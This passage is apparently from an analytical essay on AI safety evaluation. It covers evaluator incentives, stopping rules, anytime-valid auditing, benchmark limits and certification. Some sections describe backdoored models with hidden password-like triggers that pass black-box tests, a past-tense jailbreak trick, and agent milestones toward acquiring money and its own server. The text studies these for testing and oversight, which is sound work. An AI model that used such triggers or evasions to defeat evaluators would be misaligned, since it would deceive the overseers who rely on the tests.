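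Shen (2025), in *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information*, reaches a similar conclusion in a different setting. A principal consults experts who can pay to learn something about the right course of action, then hires one of them for a fixed fee to carry out their recommendation. She does best to approach them one at a time, tell them nothing about what has happened so far, and hire as soon as the remaining experts could not change her mind. Each expert then thinks they are probably early in the order and have a good chance of being hired. Shen adds that earlier papers on other problems also found it best to keep people uninformed. Withholding the history helps because evaluators then need to find the work worthwhile only on average, rather than after every possible history.

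This would fail if the evaluators learned their places in the order. If all five knew, the first two would still work for $226,000, but the third would expect to win only about $6,700 from $10,000 of effort and would idle, as would the fourth and fifth. A principal unaware of the leak would conclude from five clean reports that the chance of a flaw was 0.78%, when it was actually 5.9%. Even if evaluators could tell only whether they were first, perhaps because someone on the developer's staff mentioned earlier visitors, the other four would need about $361,000 to work.

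Evaluators must also believe that she will call no more than five of them. After five clean reports, she might be tempted to call a sixth and a seventh at the same bounty. If evaluators suspect that the list has ten names, they need a bounty of about $420,000. She could deposit the list with a notary before the first call, as with a planted flaw.

Handover notes are harder to give up. The calculations assume that each new evaluator has a 50% chance of finding what the others missed, which is more plausible if newcomers know what the others tried. But a newcomer who reads a long record of failed attacks can infer that many people have already searched. Suppose that without notes, every evaluator after the first has only a 40% chance. Five clean reports then leave a 1.6% chance of a flaw, so the principal needs a sixth to meet a 1% standard. The bounty rises to about $272,000 and her average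 bill to about $52,300. The bill is $8,400 higher than before, but that is still a small increase compared with the difficulty of promising a $1.3 million prize.

She may be able to get most of the benefit of notes without handing them over, by assigning each evaluator different kinds of attack so that they don't repeat each other's work. But she must know the field well enough to divide it sensibly, and an evaluator who receives an obscure assignment may guess that others have already taken the obvious ones.

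### Many evaluators at once

If all five evaluators search at the same time, none of them can be discouraged by the others' failures. The principal could pay $100,000 to every evaluator who finds the flaw. Each would then have the same 10% chance of winning as the first evaluator in a sequence. But a finder could pass the flaw to the other four and share $500,000 with them. Paying only one finder, chosen at random, removes the gain from sharing the flaw, but it lowers each evaluator's chance of winning to 3.9%, so the prize has to be about $258,000. Under either rule, the principal pays $50,000 on average, which covers the effort of five searches.

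Some of that effort is wasted. If there is a flaw, two or more of the five evaluators find it 81% of the time. The principal pays for duplicate searches and has to sort out duplicate reports. If the system had several flaws, she would probably get several reports of the most obvious one. Hiring the evaluators in sequence would let the developer repair that flaw before the next evaluator started.

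A shared prize also discourages people from searching at all. With one prize of $180,000, three evaluators can each expect to win $10,500, just enough to justify the effort. A fourth would lower everyone's expected winnings to about $8,400. If the principal invites exactly three, all of them search, and together they catch an existing flaw 87.5% of the time. If she invites four, each must sometimes stay out for the others to have a reason to search, and the chance of catching the flaw drops to 86%. With an unlimited crowd it drops to 73%, because the number who search varies widely and is sometimes close to zero.

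*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies this effect when people have different search costs. Each person knows only their own cost and searches if it is below a threshold. Inviting more people lowers everyone's chance of winning, so the threshold falls. In one example, most people have high costs and anyone who searches succeeds. The chance that somebody finds the object falls from 31.1% with two people to 29.2% with four, then starts to rise again. If the object is hard enough to find, inviting more people always raises this chance, because a searcher's rivals will probably fail too and so do less to reduce that searcher's chance of winning.

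Even then, a large crowd may fail to find the object. In another example, the prize is 1, a searcher succeeds half the time, and search costs are spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. Ten people find the object with probability 48% and a hundred with probability 74%, but no number of people can raise it to 80%. An unlimited crowd is certain to succeed only if some people are willing to search for almost nothing, out of curiosity or for the reputation. Gersbach and colleagues also show that a single prize gives a higher chance of success than splitting the same money among several finders.

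For safety testing, then, a short list of invited evaluators may be better than an open call. The 2026 version of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* supports short lists for another reason. It models software that is already on sale, where invited researchers race malicious hackers to find severe bugs first. The best number of researchers to invite is smaller than the expected number of attackers, though it rises with that number. The race also makes speed valuable, because an attacker may find a flaw in a released system while the principal is still waiting for the first report. Outsiders have little access to an AI system before release, so a second round of testing at that stage only takes more time.

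The table compares ways of buying up to five searches in the running example. It leaves out the cost of familiarising newcomers. When several evaluators search at once, only one finder gets the prize.

| Arrangement | Largest prize | Average payment | Average number of rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One evaluator throughout | $1.3 million | $251,900 | 4.4 |
| New evaluators who know their place | $1.3 million | $43,900 | 4.4 |
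| New evaluators who do not | $226,000 | $43,900 | 4.4 |
| Two at once, then three more | $583,000 | $45,500 | 1.9 |
| Five at once | $258,000 | $50,000 | 1 |

Hiring new evaluators one at a time saves only about $6,100 compared with hiring them all at once, because most systems in the example have no flaw, so all five searches go ahead. It also takes 3.4 more rounds on average, so it is worthwhile only if a round of delay costs less than about $1,800. A developer with a commercial launch waiting would probably lose far more than that. The saving is larger for an early prototype that very likely has a flaw. If the prior chance of a flaw is 80%, hiring one at a time takes 2.6 searches on average instead of five, and it is worthwhile if a round of delay costs less than about $15,800.

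Testing in two batches is often a good compromise. Hiring two evaluators first, and three more only if both reports are clean, achieves about three-quarters of the saving from hiring up to five one at a time, and takes less than one extra round on average.

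## When should the testing stop?

The comparisons above end at five searches because a sixth would cost the principal more than it saves her. Suppose she will release the system unless somebody finds a flaw. Another search then helps her only if the system has a flaw and the evaluator finds it, so she should keep hiring as long as

b × d × avoidable loss > price of a diligent search,

where b is still the current probability of a flaw and d the detection probability. The *avoidable loss* is what she saves by catching a flaw before release, which is $2 million in the running example. With d at 50% and a price of $10,000, the two sides are equal when b is 1%.

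| Clean reports so far | Probability of a flaw | Average saving from the next search | Worth $10,000? | Worth $20,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | $200,000 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 11.1% | $111,100 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 5.9% | $58,800 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3.0% | $30,300 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1.5% | $15,400 | yes | no |
| 5 | 0.78% | $7,800 | no | no |

She therefore stops after five clean reports. If evaluators earn a rent that doubles the price to $20,000, the threshold rises to 2% and she stops after four.

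Larger stakes add few searches, because each clean report roughly halves the probability of a flaw. If the loss is $20 million instead of $2 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%, which takes eight clean reports. Catching a flaw can also save her less than the harm it would cause, because she may lose the system's earnings. If she would shelve a flawed system that would have earned her $1 million, catching the flaw saves her only $1 million of the $2 million loss, and she stops after four clean reports.

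### When looking one step ahead is enough

The rule compares the value of the next search with its price and ignores later searches. This works in the running example because every clean report makes the next search less valuable, while the price stays the same. If the sixth search isn't worth buying, the seventh is worth even less. Buying both would save about $11,600 on average and cost almost $20,000.

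A large fixed cost changes this. Suppose the developer has to build a secure testing environment for $250,000 before searching can begin. The first search would save $200,000 and cost $260,000, so a principal who looked only one step ahead would never begin. Five searches would save $387,500 and cost about $293,900 on average, including the environment. She should therefore build it, after which the 1% threshold applies again.

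She can also stop too early when evaluators differ in skill. Suppose that after four clean reports, the next available evaluator finds an existing flaw only 10% of the time. That search would save about $3,100, so she would stop. But if a specialist who finds flaws 90% of the time becomes available next month at the same price, she should wait, because the specialist's search would save $27,700.

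Repairs are a more common complication. Suppose a system has either no flaws or two, each of which would cause a loss of $1 million, and a search of a flawed system has a 50% chance of finding one of them. After four clean reports, the next search has a 0.77% chance of finding a flaw. Repairing that flaw would save $1 million, which adds $7,700 to the value of the search. Once one flaw is found, the principal would also know that there is another. She would then keep hiring evaluators until one found it, at an average cost of $20,000, and save a second $1 million. The search is therefore worth about $15,200 in total, and she should buy it.

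### Stopping does not mean the system is safe

The stopping threshold depends on what a search costs and what it saves, so it can differ from the safety standard, which limits the risk a certificate may leave. Five clean reports satisfy both the threshold and a 1% standard. A 0.5% standard needs a sixth report, which would bring the probability down to 0.39%, but this principal would stop at five because the sixth search would cost $10,000 and save only $7,800.

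The principal would choose a 0.5% threshold herself if the loss were $4 million, so such a gap can arise when part of the harm falls on other people. A regulator could close the gap by paying about $2,250 towards the sixth search, or by forbidding release without a certificate. If a certificate were required, the sixth report would also determine whether the principal could release the system at all, so she would buy it if release were worth more than about $18,000 to her.

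The gap can be much wider when evaluators may all be idle. In the earlier example, the evaluators either all work or all idle, with equal probability. Suppose each search costs a flat $10,000. After four clean reports, the chance of a flaw is still 11.7%. A fifth search would save only about $6,900, because most of the remaining risk comes from the case where all the evaluators are idle. If the principal put the 11.7% into the formula with a detection probability of 50%, she would calculate a saving of $117,000. She should stop hiring from this group because another search costs more than it saves, but the system is nowhere near safe enough to certify.

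After each report, the principal can reject the system, certify it or continue testing. She rejects it if an evaluator has demonstrated a flaw. She certifies it if the probability of a flaw is low enough to meet the standard and another search would cost more than it is worth. Otherwise she continues testing, unless the standard cannot be met at a price she is willing to pay. In that case she has to withhold the certificate even though nobody has found a flaw.

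### When the evidence is noisy

In the cases so far, a single demonstration was enough to prove a flaw. But often a test yields only a rate, because a model refuses some dangerous requests and answers others. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses 90% of a certain kind of request, and the principal fears that the true figure is 70%. A single answer or refusal is not enough to tell which figure is right.

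The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, summarise his solution as two limits on the tester's belief that the product is good. The tester approves when the belief reaches the upper limit, rejects when it falls to the lower one, and keeps testing in between. In the running example, evidence for safety only builds up until a flaw ends the search, but when test results are noisy, the belief can move either way.

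To apply this to the model, the tester keeps a score that starts at 1 and measures the evidence against the developer's claim. An answered request is three times as likely if the refusal rate is 70% as if it is 90% (30% against 10%), so it multiplies the score by 3. A refusal multiplies it by 7/9. The tester fails the model if the score reaches 20 and passes it if the score falls to 1/20. Three answered requests in a row bring the score to 27, and the model fails. Twelve refusals in a row bring it to 0.049, and the model passes. If the principal started with a 20% chance that the refusal rate was 70%, those twelve refusals reduce it to 1.2%, and a thirteenth reduces it to 0.9%.

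An ordinary significance test does not allow this kind of stopping, because it assumes that the tester decides in advance how many requests to send. Suppose the true refusal rate is exactly 90%. If the tester checks once, after 20 requests, whether the number of failures is significant at the 5% level, the chance of wrongly failing the model is 4.3%. If the tester checks after every request and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to 9.1% by the twentieth request, because each check is another opportunity to be misled by a run of bad luck. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking is certain to reject a true claim eventually.

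A bet shows why the score avoids this problem. A gambler who doubts the developer's claim starts with $1 and stakes all the money on each request in turn. The money triples if the model answers and shrinks to 7/9 of its value if the model refuses. If the refusal rate is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 7/9 + 0.1 × 3 = 1, so the bet is fair and no stopping rule can make it profitable on average. The gambler therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, because if the chance were higher, playing until reaching $20 and then stopping would be profitable on average.

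A test is *anytime-valid* if its error rate holds whatever rule the tester uses to decide when to stop. The gambler's money is an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence against the claim under test. If the claim is true, the average of this measure is at most 1 at any stopping point. Wald's test uses one such measure with limits set in advance. More general e-processes also let the tester use earlier results to choose what to test next and how much to bet on it, as long as the tester places each bet before seeing its outcome.

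This freedom can make the test take longer. If the tester spends the first twelve requests on topics where the model always refuses, the score drops to 0.049, and it then takes six answered requests in a row, rather than three, to reach 20. Zhou and colleagues reduce this delay by splitting the gambler's stake among bets that begin at different times. If half the stake had stayed out of play until the thirteenth request, four answered requests would have been enough.

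### What an adaptive audit can conclude

Zhou and colleagues designed their method for testers who look for the kinds of input that an AI system handles worst. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a certain share of use and on which the system's average score falls below a minimum. Testers can move from one suspected group to another as results come in.

The auditor tests two opposing claims at once: that the system has no failure mode, and that the auditor's search will find one within a set number of tests. The system fails the audit if there is strong evidence against the first claim, and passes if there is strong evidence against the second. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

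An auditor can fail a system before using up the testing budget, but cannot reliably pass one that early. Zhou and colleagues prove that, until the budget is used up, a test with a 5% error rate can correctly pass a system at most 5% of the time, because the auditor may be about to find a problem. The principal in the running example learns something from the first clean report, but only because she assumes a prior probability and a detection probability, neither of which Zhou and colleagues assume.

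The first experiment tested the method on science questions, using a simulated system whose performance in chemistry had been deliberately worsened. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 observations to prove it. Auditors who had to find it needed more, but they detected the weakness more often than auditors who followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. In a second experiment, a language model extracted facts about patients' lives, such as whether they had stable housing, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the type of fact. The adaptive auditor was not told the types, yet it learned to concentrate on those with the lowest accuracy.

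The auditors with fixed plans often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, since the systems had survived those particular audits, but that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness. A pass supports that conclusion only if the auditor would be sure to find a failure mode eventually. An evaluator who sends a hundred harmless requests will also pass the system, so anytime-valid statistics don't protect the principal from an idle evaluator, although they do protect against stopping when the results happen to look good.

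### Stopping when the estimate is precise

Testers also need to know when to stop repeating a standardised test. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool the UK AI Security Institute has released for this purpose. Evaluators usually run every question in a test the same number of times, even when they already know how the model performs on some of them. Optstop estimates a range of plausible values for the model's success rate and ends the run when that range is narrow enough, for example 5 percentage points wide. It can also end the run when the range has almost stopped narrowing.

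Pilditch tried the tool in nine settings, one for each combination of three types of scoring and low, medium or high performance. Each setting had about 200 questions, each repeated ten times. Every test ran to the end, and the tool recorded where it would have stopped.

| Result across the nine settings | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Trials saved, smallest | 57.2% |
| Trials saved, average | 81.1% |
| Trials saved, largest | 97.3% |
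| Average change in the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) | 0.006 |
| Largest change in the score | 0.022 |

AISI's *Optimal stopping* warns that savings may be smaller when evaluators plan fewer trials. It also suggests using the savings to test harder cases. This could be important for safety, because AISI has found that fixed budgets can lead evaluators to underestimate what the newest AI agents can do.

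But optstop stops testing once its estimate is precise enough, whether or not the model is safe. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task 40% of the time, the tool stops once it has measured that rate precisely, just as it would for a model that almost never succeeds. The principal still has to compare the result with her safety standard.

Precision is also a poor guide when success is rare. In a simple model that treats all success rates as equally likely at the start, about 80 failed attempts in a row narrow the range to 5 points. Yet 80 attempts have a 92% chance of missing a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 attempts. As a safeguard, Pilditch's tool treats the range as five times as wide as it is when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In the simple model, this raises the number of attempts to about 415, which still leaves a 66% chance of missing the behaviour. The nine settings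 did not test the safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but Pilditch checked it separately.

### Who decides when to stop

A developer who runs its own tests has a reason to stop when the results look good. With an ordinary significance test, this can raise the error rate, as described above. An anytime-valid test prevents that, but the developer can still stop as soon as it has just enough evidence for approval.

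Henry and Ottaviani study when testing stops in a model based on drug regulation. An applicant pays for research, everyone sees the results, and the applicant gains from approval whether or not the product is good. If the applicant can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops testing as soon as the regulator would be willing to approve.

Suppose the regulator would approve any AI system with at most a 5% chance of a flaw, and testing is free and could eventually reveal whether a system is flawed. Of 1,000 systems, 200 have a flaw. Each developer tests until the chance of a flaw either falls to 5% or rises to 100%. The regulator then approves 842 systems, including all 800 safe ones and 42 flawed ones. Her estimate of the risk is correct each time, but at 5% she is indifferent between approving and rejecting. On average, the tests therefore leave her no better off than rejecting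 everything would.

A regulator who can refuse approval and ask for more evidence sets a higher standard than one who cannot. If developers pay for testing, the higher standard makes them give up sooner when early results are poor, because approval is further away. Henry and Ottaviani show that the regulator does better to commit in advance to a standard between these two levels. Applicants then test for longer than they would under the higher standard, and both sides gain.

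They also find that letting the applicant decide can be better for society when research or delay is costly, because the applicant is less likely to give up on good products. Here, the benefit to society includes the applicant's profits as well as the public's losses. The result also assumes that the regulator knows how much research took place. If a developer could commission tests privately and show the regulator only the clean reports, she could not correct for the missing ones.

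McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, lets the regulator commit to any approval rule, including one that changes as results arrive. The applicant pays for the tests and can quit at any time. The best rule starts with a fixed standard. If the results are so poor that the applicant is about to quit, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the tests going. She never raises it again, lowers it further only if the evidence reaches a new low, and at some point lets the applicant give up. As a result, products that take longer to test are more likely to be approved by mistake.

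McClellan's regulator lowers her standard for approval because she cannot pay for research, so a better chance of approval is the only reward she can offer. A principal who can pay safety evaluators does not have to lower her standard to get another search.

McClellan also considers applicants who know more about their product than the regulator does. In this case, the regulator may offer a fast track, with a lower standard at first, to applicants who say they are confident. If their results fall to a certain level, they have to continue under a stricter standard. An applicant who has exaggerated is more likely to reach that level, which makes the fast track less tempting to applicants with weak products.

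### Keeping unsafe systems from applying

The approval rule also affects who applies. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) studies a regulator who announces a significance level. Each applicant then decides whether to take part and how large a trial to run. Suppose a trial costs $50,000, approval is worth $2 million, and an unsafe system passes 5% of the time. Applying is then worth $100,000 on average, which is more than the trial costs, so even a developer who knows its system is unsafe will apply. At a 1% level, applying is worth only $20,000, and that developer stays away. But a stricter level can also deter developers of safe systems that would earn little. Hossain and colleagues therefore count it as an error when a good product never reaches the regulator, as well as when the regulator approves a bad one.

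Their applicants choose the size of the trial before it starts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this work to applicants who watch the results and stop whenever they like. An applicant pays a fee to enter and earns a reward that depends on the evidence. Chugg and colleagues ask which rewards make entry unprofitable on average for every applicant with a bad product, however it decides when to stop. If the reward is paid at the end, these are exactly the rewards that form an e-process when divided by the entry fee.

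In the refusal example, the developer now has to provide evidence against the possibility that its model refuses only 70% of requests. The score is therefore inverted, so each refusal multiplies it by 9/7 and each answered request divides it by 3. A model that refuses only 70% has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching a score of 40. If entry costs $50,000 and a certificate is worth $2 million, requiring a score of 40 is enough to deter a developer who knows its model is that bad. A model that refuses every request reaches 40 after 15 requests. If the certificate is worth $20 million, the required score rises to 400, which the same model reaches after 24 requests. The evidence required should therefore depend on how much the certificate is worth as well as on how dangerous a mistake would be.

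The regulator can also divide the reward into stages. She might allow a limited release worth $250,000 at a score of 10 and a full release worth another $2 million at a score of 80. A developer with a bad model expects at most $25,000 from each stage, for a total of $50,000, which equals the entry fee. This analysis assumes the developer pays only to enter and not for each further test, so real testing costs would deter a developer with a bad model more.

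The customer can also stop the work when it suits them. If they have promised to pay only if every task succeeds, they can leave after the first failure and pay nothing, and a provider who expects this has no reason to do good work. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* proposes basing payment on how likely the results so far would be with and without the costlier work, so that good work is worthwhile for the provider no matter when the customer leaves.

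In Balmaceda and colleagues' model, an expert who decides when to stop gathers better information than one who works for a fixed period, but must be paid more. The client sometimes reduces this extra pay by also hiring the expert to carry out the project. That may suit a software consultant, but a safety evaluator who earns money from the release has the same reason as the developer to stop testing early.

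### Why the rule has to come first

Anytime-valid methods let a tester change plans between results, but not reinterpret a result after seeing it. A tester who could reinterpret results would always find evidence for the preferred conclusion, just as a gambler who could choose each bet after seeing its result would always win. The principal therefore has to decide before testing what counts as a failure and which requests belong to the test.

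She also needs to commit to the standard. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, a regulator who has promised to approve at a certain level is tempted to ask for more evidence once the applicant reaches it, since the applicant pays for the extra tests. Applicants who expect this give up earlier. Under McClellan's fast track, the regulator is instead tempted to be lenient, because moving an applicant to the stricter standard leaves both sides worse off at that point. But the threat of that move keeps weaker applicants out.

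McClellan argues that a drug regulator can keep such promises because it handles many drugs and would lose the trust of future applicants if it broke them. A body that certified only a few AI systems a year would have less to lose, so it might need a published rule or a contract to make its promises believable.

A principal facing a launch date has a simpler reason to commit to a stopping rule in advance. After four clean reports the chance of a flaw is 1.5%, and she could easily decide that this is close enough to 1%. The rule should also cover what happens after a repair, when the developer will want the earlier clean reports to count. Those reports describe the system before the repair, and the evaluators who wrote them missed the flaw someone else later found.

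## When is outside testing enough for a safety certificate?

A certificate usually covers far more situations than anyone can test. *Exhaustive testing* means checking every input or situation that the safety claim covers, and it is impractical even for small systems. A program that takes a 40-bit input, about five typed characters, has 1.1 trillion possible inputs. Checking a thousand per second would take 35 years, and chatbot prompts are much longer than five characters.

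A limited search can stand in for an exhaustive one if five conditions hold:

1. A diligent evaluator would find a flaw of the certified kind with a known probability.
2. The evaluators' pay makes diligence worthwhile.
3. Evaluators do not tend to miss the same flaws.
4. The remaining risk is below a standard that the principal has stated.
5. The system that people use is the one the evaluators tested.

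In the running example, five clean reports leave a 0.78% chance of a flaw, which meets a 1% standard. But the belief formula behind that figure assumes that several of these conditions hold. The table shows the actual chance of a flaw when one of them fails and the principal does not notice.

| What is wrong | After five clean reports | After ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.78% | 0.02% |
| A diligent evaluator finds a flaw 30% of the time, not 50% | 4.0% | 0.70% |
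| One flaw in ten is of a kind that no evaluator can find | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| No evaluator works | 20% | 20% |
| Half of all flaws are easy (found 90% of the time) and half are hard (10%) | 6.9% | 4.2% |
| An update after testing has a 2% chance of adding a flaw | 2.8% | 2.0% |

More reports make up for a low detection probability fairly quickly, but they help much less with the other problems. Suppose some flaws are easy to find and others hard, but evaluators still find half of all flaws on average. If an easy flaw exists, the first report or two will probably reveal it, so any flaw that remains is almost certainly hard, and the principal would need 24 clean reports to meet the 1% standard. If she planted flaws of both sorts to measure detection, she would get 50% and wrongly think that the formula applied.

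If evaluators cannot find one kind of flaw, the principal can leave that kind out of the certificate. After five clean reports, the chance that a flaw of the other kinds remains is 0.68%, so the narrower certificate still meets the standard.

The principal also has to state the standard itself. Otherwise, a certificate issued after two clean reports, with a 5.9% chance of a flaw, would look the same as one issued after five. The point at which another search is no longer worth its cost cannot serve as that standard.

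### Random trials and directed search

A principal who does not trust an assumed detection probability can run random trials instead. If a system fails in a fraction r of all uses, it passes n independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to 5% when r = 3/n. A system with a failure rate above 3/n would therefore have less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Certifying a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, and certifying a rate below 1 in a million takes about three million.

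Even then, she has only bounded how often the system fails, and it may still have flaws. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it a million times a day. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. If attackers write one request in ten and the trials contain none of their requests, the bound does not cover attacks.

Directed search can be far more efficient than random sampling. An evaluator who knows the past-tense trick for getting round safety training can try it at once, instead of waiting for it to come up in a random sample. Suppose a diligent evaluator has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that appears in one random trial in 10,000. It takes about 6,900 random trials to have the same chance, so five such evaluators provide as much evidence as about 35,000 trials. If the flaw appears once in a million trials, they provide as much as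 about 3.5 million. But this comparison depends on the 50% detection probability, which someone has to estimate, while the number of random trials can be counted.

### What a clean benchmark can certify

Most published safety tests use a fixed list of prompts and count the harmful answers, which makes them closer to random trials than to directed searches. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on such a list can show. She defines an evaluation's *evidential ceiling* as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds of elevated versus acceptable risk, given a fixed testing budget.

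In her main example, an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one. If the dangerous model's rate is p, each harmless answer multiplies the odds that the tested model is dangerous by (1 − p) / (1 − p/2). Harmless answers to all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited list, therefore cut the odds about 14-fold when p is 1 in 100, but only 1.3-fold when p is 1 in 1,000 and hardly at all when p is 1 in 10,000.

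| Harm rate of a dangerous model | Clean prompts needed to halve the odds of danger | Clean prompts needed to keep its chance of passing below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 299,572 |

The 3/n rule again gives the numbers in the last column. The numbers in the middle column would be about half as large if the acceptable model never gave harmful answers, so part of the difficulty is telling a bad model from one that is only twice as good.

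If testing is limited to 100,000 prompts, a clean benchmark result cannot even halve the odds of a harm rarer than about 1 in 72,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, because nobody has good measurements. Her result shows that a clean benchmark alone cannot justify certifying a system as free of such a danger, provided that the prompts are approximately independent and the scoring rule stays fixed. A stricter rule that also counts borderline answers would raise the measured rate and could make the danger common enough for the benchmark to test.

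Kaur then audited eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 items, including one that measures needless refusals and one multiple-choice test. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of passing a dangerous model below 5% when its harm rate is 1 in 100. None is large enough when the rate is 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a dangerous model would pass AdvBench without giving a harmful answer 59% of the time. Comparing two models is harder. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, the suites would detect that one model was twice as safe as another between 15% and 59% of the time. The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates, so it does not rank the suites by quality.

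Benchmarks probably provide less evidence than their size suggests, because they often contain many prompts written from one template. If 520 prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they carry about as much information as 153 independent prompts. Kaur also compared AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary conversations, though, so the comparison does not show how much the suites differ from real attacks.

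Her calculations are more favourable to skilled attackers. Suppose an expert's whole campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger ninefold, about as much as 4,400 benchmark prompts do when p is 1 in 1,000. If the campaign would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, even five failed campaigns cut the odds less than eightfold. So a high success rate against dangerous models does not by itself make an attacker's failure informative. This problem does not arise in the running example, because an acceptable system has no flaw to find.

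An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each one based on the previous answer, has run only one campaign. A principal who counted the prompts as a hundred independent trials would greatly overstate her evidence.

### Failures that tests are unlikely to trigger

Benchmarks are especially weak when a failure depends on something that is rare in tests but common in use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow but which is used where it snows all winter. Srivastava studies models that behave exactly like a safe model unless a hidden trigger is present. In a black-box evaluation, the evaluator sees only the model's outputs.

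Suppose the trigger is present in 1 in 10,000 tests and 1 in 10 real uses, and always makes the dangerous model cause harm. A thousand random tests have a 90% chance of missing it, in which case the safe and dangerous models give identical results. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two models, the evaluator's estimate of the failure rate will be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. The evaluator needs about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once, as the 3/n rule suggests.

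He also proves a limit for evaluators who choose each test based on earlier results. He places the trigger at random, so every new input has the same small chance of containing it and choosing tests cleverly does not help. But a randomly placed trigger is on average no more common in use than in tests, so with a trigger frequency of 1 in 10,000 the guaranteed average error is at most 0.0025 percentage points, which matters only if a single failure is catastrophic.

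Srivastava uses cryptography to construct a large gap that clever testers cannot close. His trigger works like a password that the model's deployers can produce but the evaluator cannot guess. A model with such a trigger would pass any practical number of black-box tests and then cause harm every time it is used. This rules out a certificate that promises safety for every possible model based on outputs alone. Srivastava acknowledges that the result does not show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers. A principal who worries about such triggers would need to look inside the model or at how the developer trained it.

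### Averages and worst cases

The limits of testing differ for a claim about average performance and a claim that a system never fails. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) covers both.

For averages, suppose 50 hospitals use the same medical assistant and the principal wants to certify its error rate at each of them. If the hospitals' questions have nothing in common, she may need 50 times as many tests as for one hospital. If they overlap, she can draw questions from a shared pool and give each result more weight for the hospitals where that question is more common. The number of tests she needs is then roughly proportional to

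(1 + V) × log(m / δ) / ε²,

where m is the number of hospitals, ε the error she will tolerate and δ the chance she will accept of exceeding it. V is the *χ²-radius* (chi-squared radius), which measures how far the hospitals' questions differ from the best shared pool. It is 0 if all the hospitals ask the same questions and 49 if 50 hospitals have none in common. When V is small, adding hospitals therefore costs very little. The result assumes that the evaluator knows what mixture of questions each hospital asks and that the model does not change during testing.

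Wu and colleagues consider a worst case in which a system either never fails or fails on one hidden block of inputs. They prove that black-box tests cannot reliably tell the two apart unless the tests cover a substantial share of all inputs or the block is large. For the 40-bit program, a million tests have at most a 25% chance of hitting a block of about 275,000 failing inputs. Knowing that the program is simple does not help, because a short program can contain such a block. If the same million tests are drawn at random, a principal can certify that the average failure rate is below about three in a million, but she cannot honestly claim that there are no failures.

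Wu and colleagues also give an exception, the *parity function*, which reports whether the number of ones in a chosen set of bits is odd. Any wrong parity function disagrees with the right one on exactly half of all inputs, so ten random tests catch a wrong one 99.9% of the time. The tests work because any error is known in advance to be widespread. The 50% detection probability in the running example is a similar claim about flaws. For most dangerous behaviour in AI systems, the evidence for such a claim is experience with earlier flaws, which is much weaker than a proof.

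### Dangers that take many steps

An AI agent may have to pass several milestones, such as opening an account, obtaining money and setting up its own server, before it can do serious harm. Agents rarely complete the whole sequence, so evaluators sometimes start them from a prepared state just before each milestone. In a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, two Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of the four milestones in one such task.

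What this record can certify depends on how much progress the agent loses when an attempt fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts, each a try at one milestone, an agent could make before its chance of completing all four milestones might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the forty failed tests cover at least 169 attempts, or 185 by a more exact computer calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, they cover only 10.

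The record is compatible with a success rate of about 8.8% at every milestone. At that rate, an agent that loses its progress when it fails has about a 1 in 16,600 chance, from any given starting point, of the four successes in a row it needs. An agent that keeps its progress needs only four successes in total, however many failures come between them. The gap between the two cases grows with the number of attempts. To certify a risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts, evaluators need about 1,200 failed tests in the first case and about 16 million in the second. A certificate for an agent is therefore incomplete unless it states how many attempts it covers and what the agent loses when it fails.

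The calculation assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal and is never more likely to succeed in deployment than it was from the prepared states. The tests do not check this assumption. An agent that learns from its failures would violate it, and so would one whose successes at different milestones share a cause. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of knowing a trick that gets it past every milestone and otherwise fails at all of them. Separate tests would show a 10% success rate at each, and multiplying two of these rates gives a 1% chance of passing both, but the actual chance is 10%. The same problem arises when evaluators all idle together.

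### Systems that recognise tests

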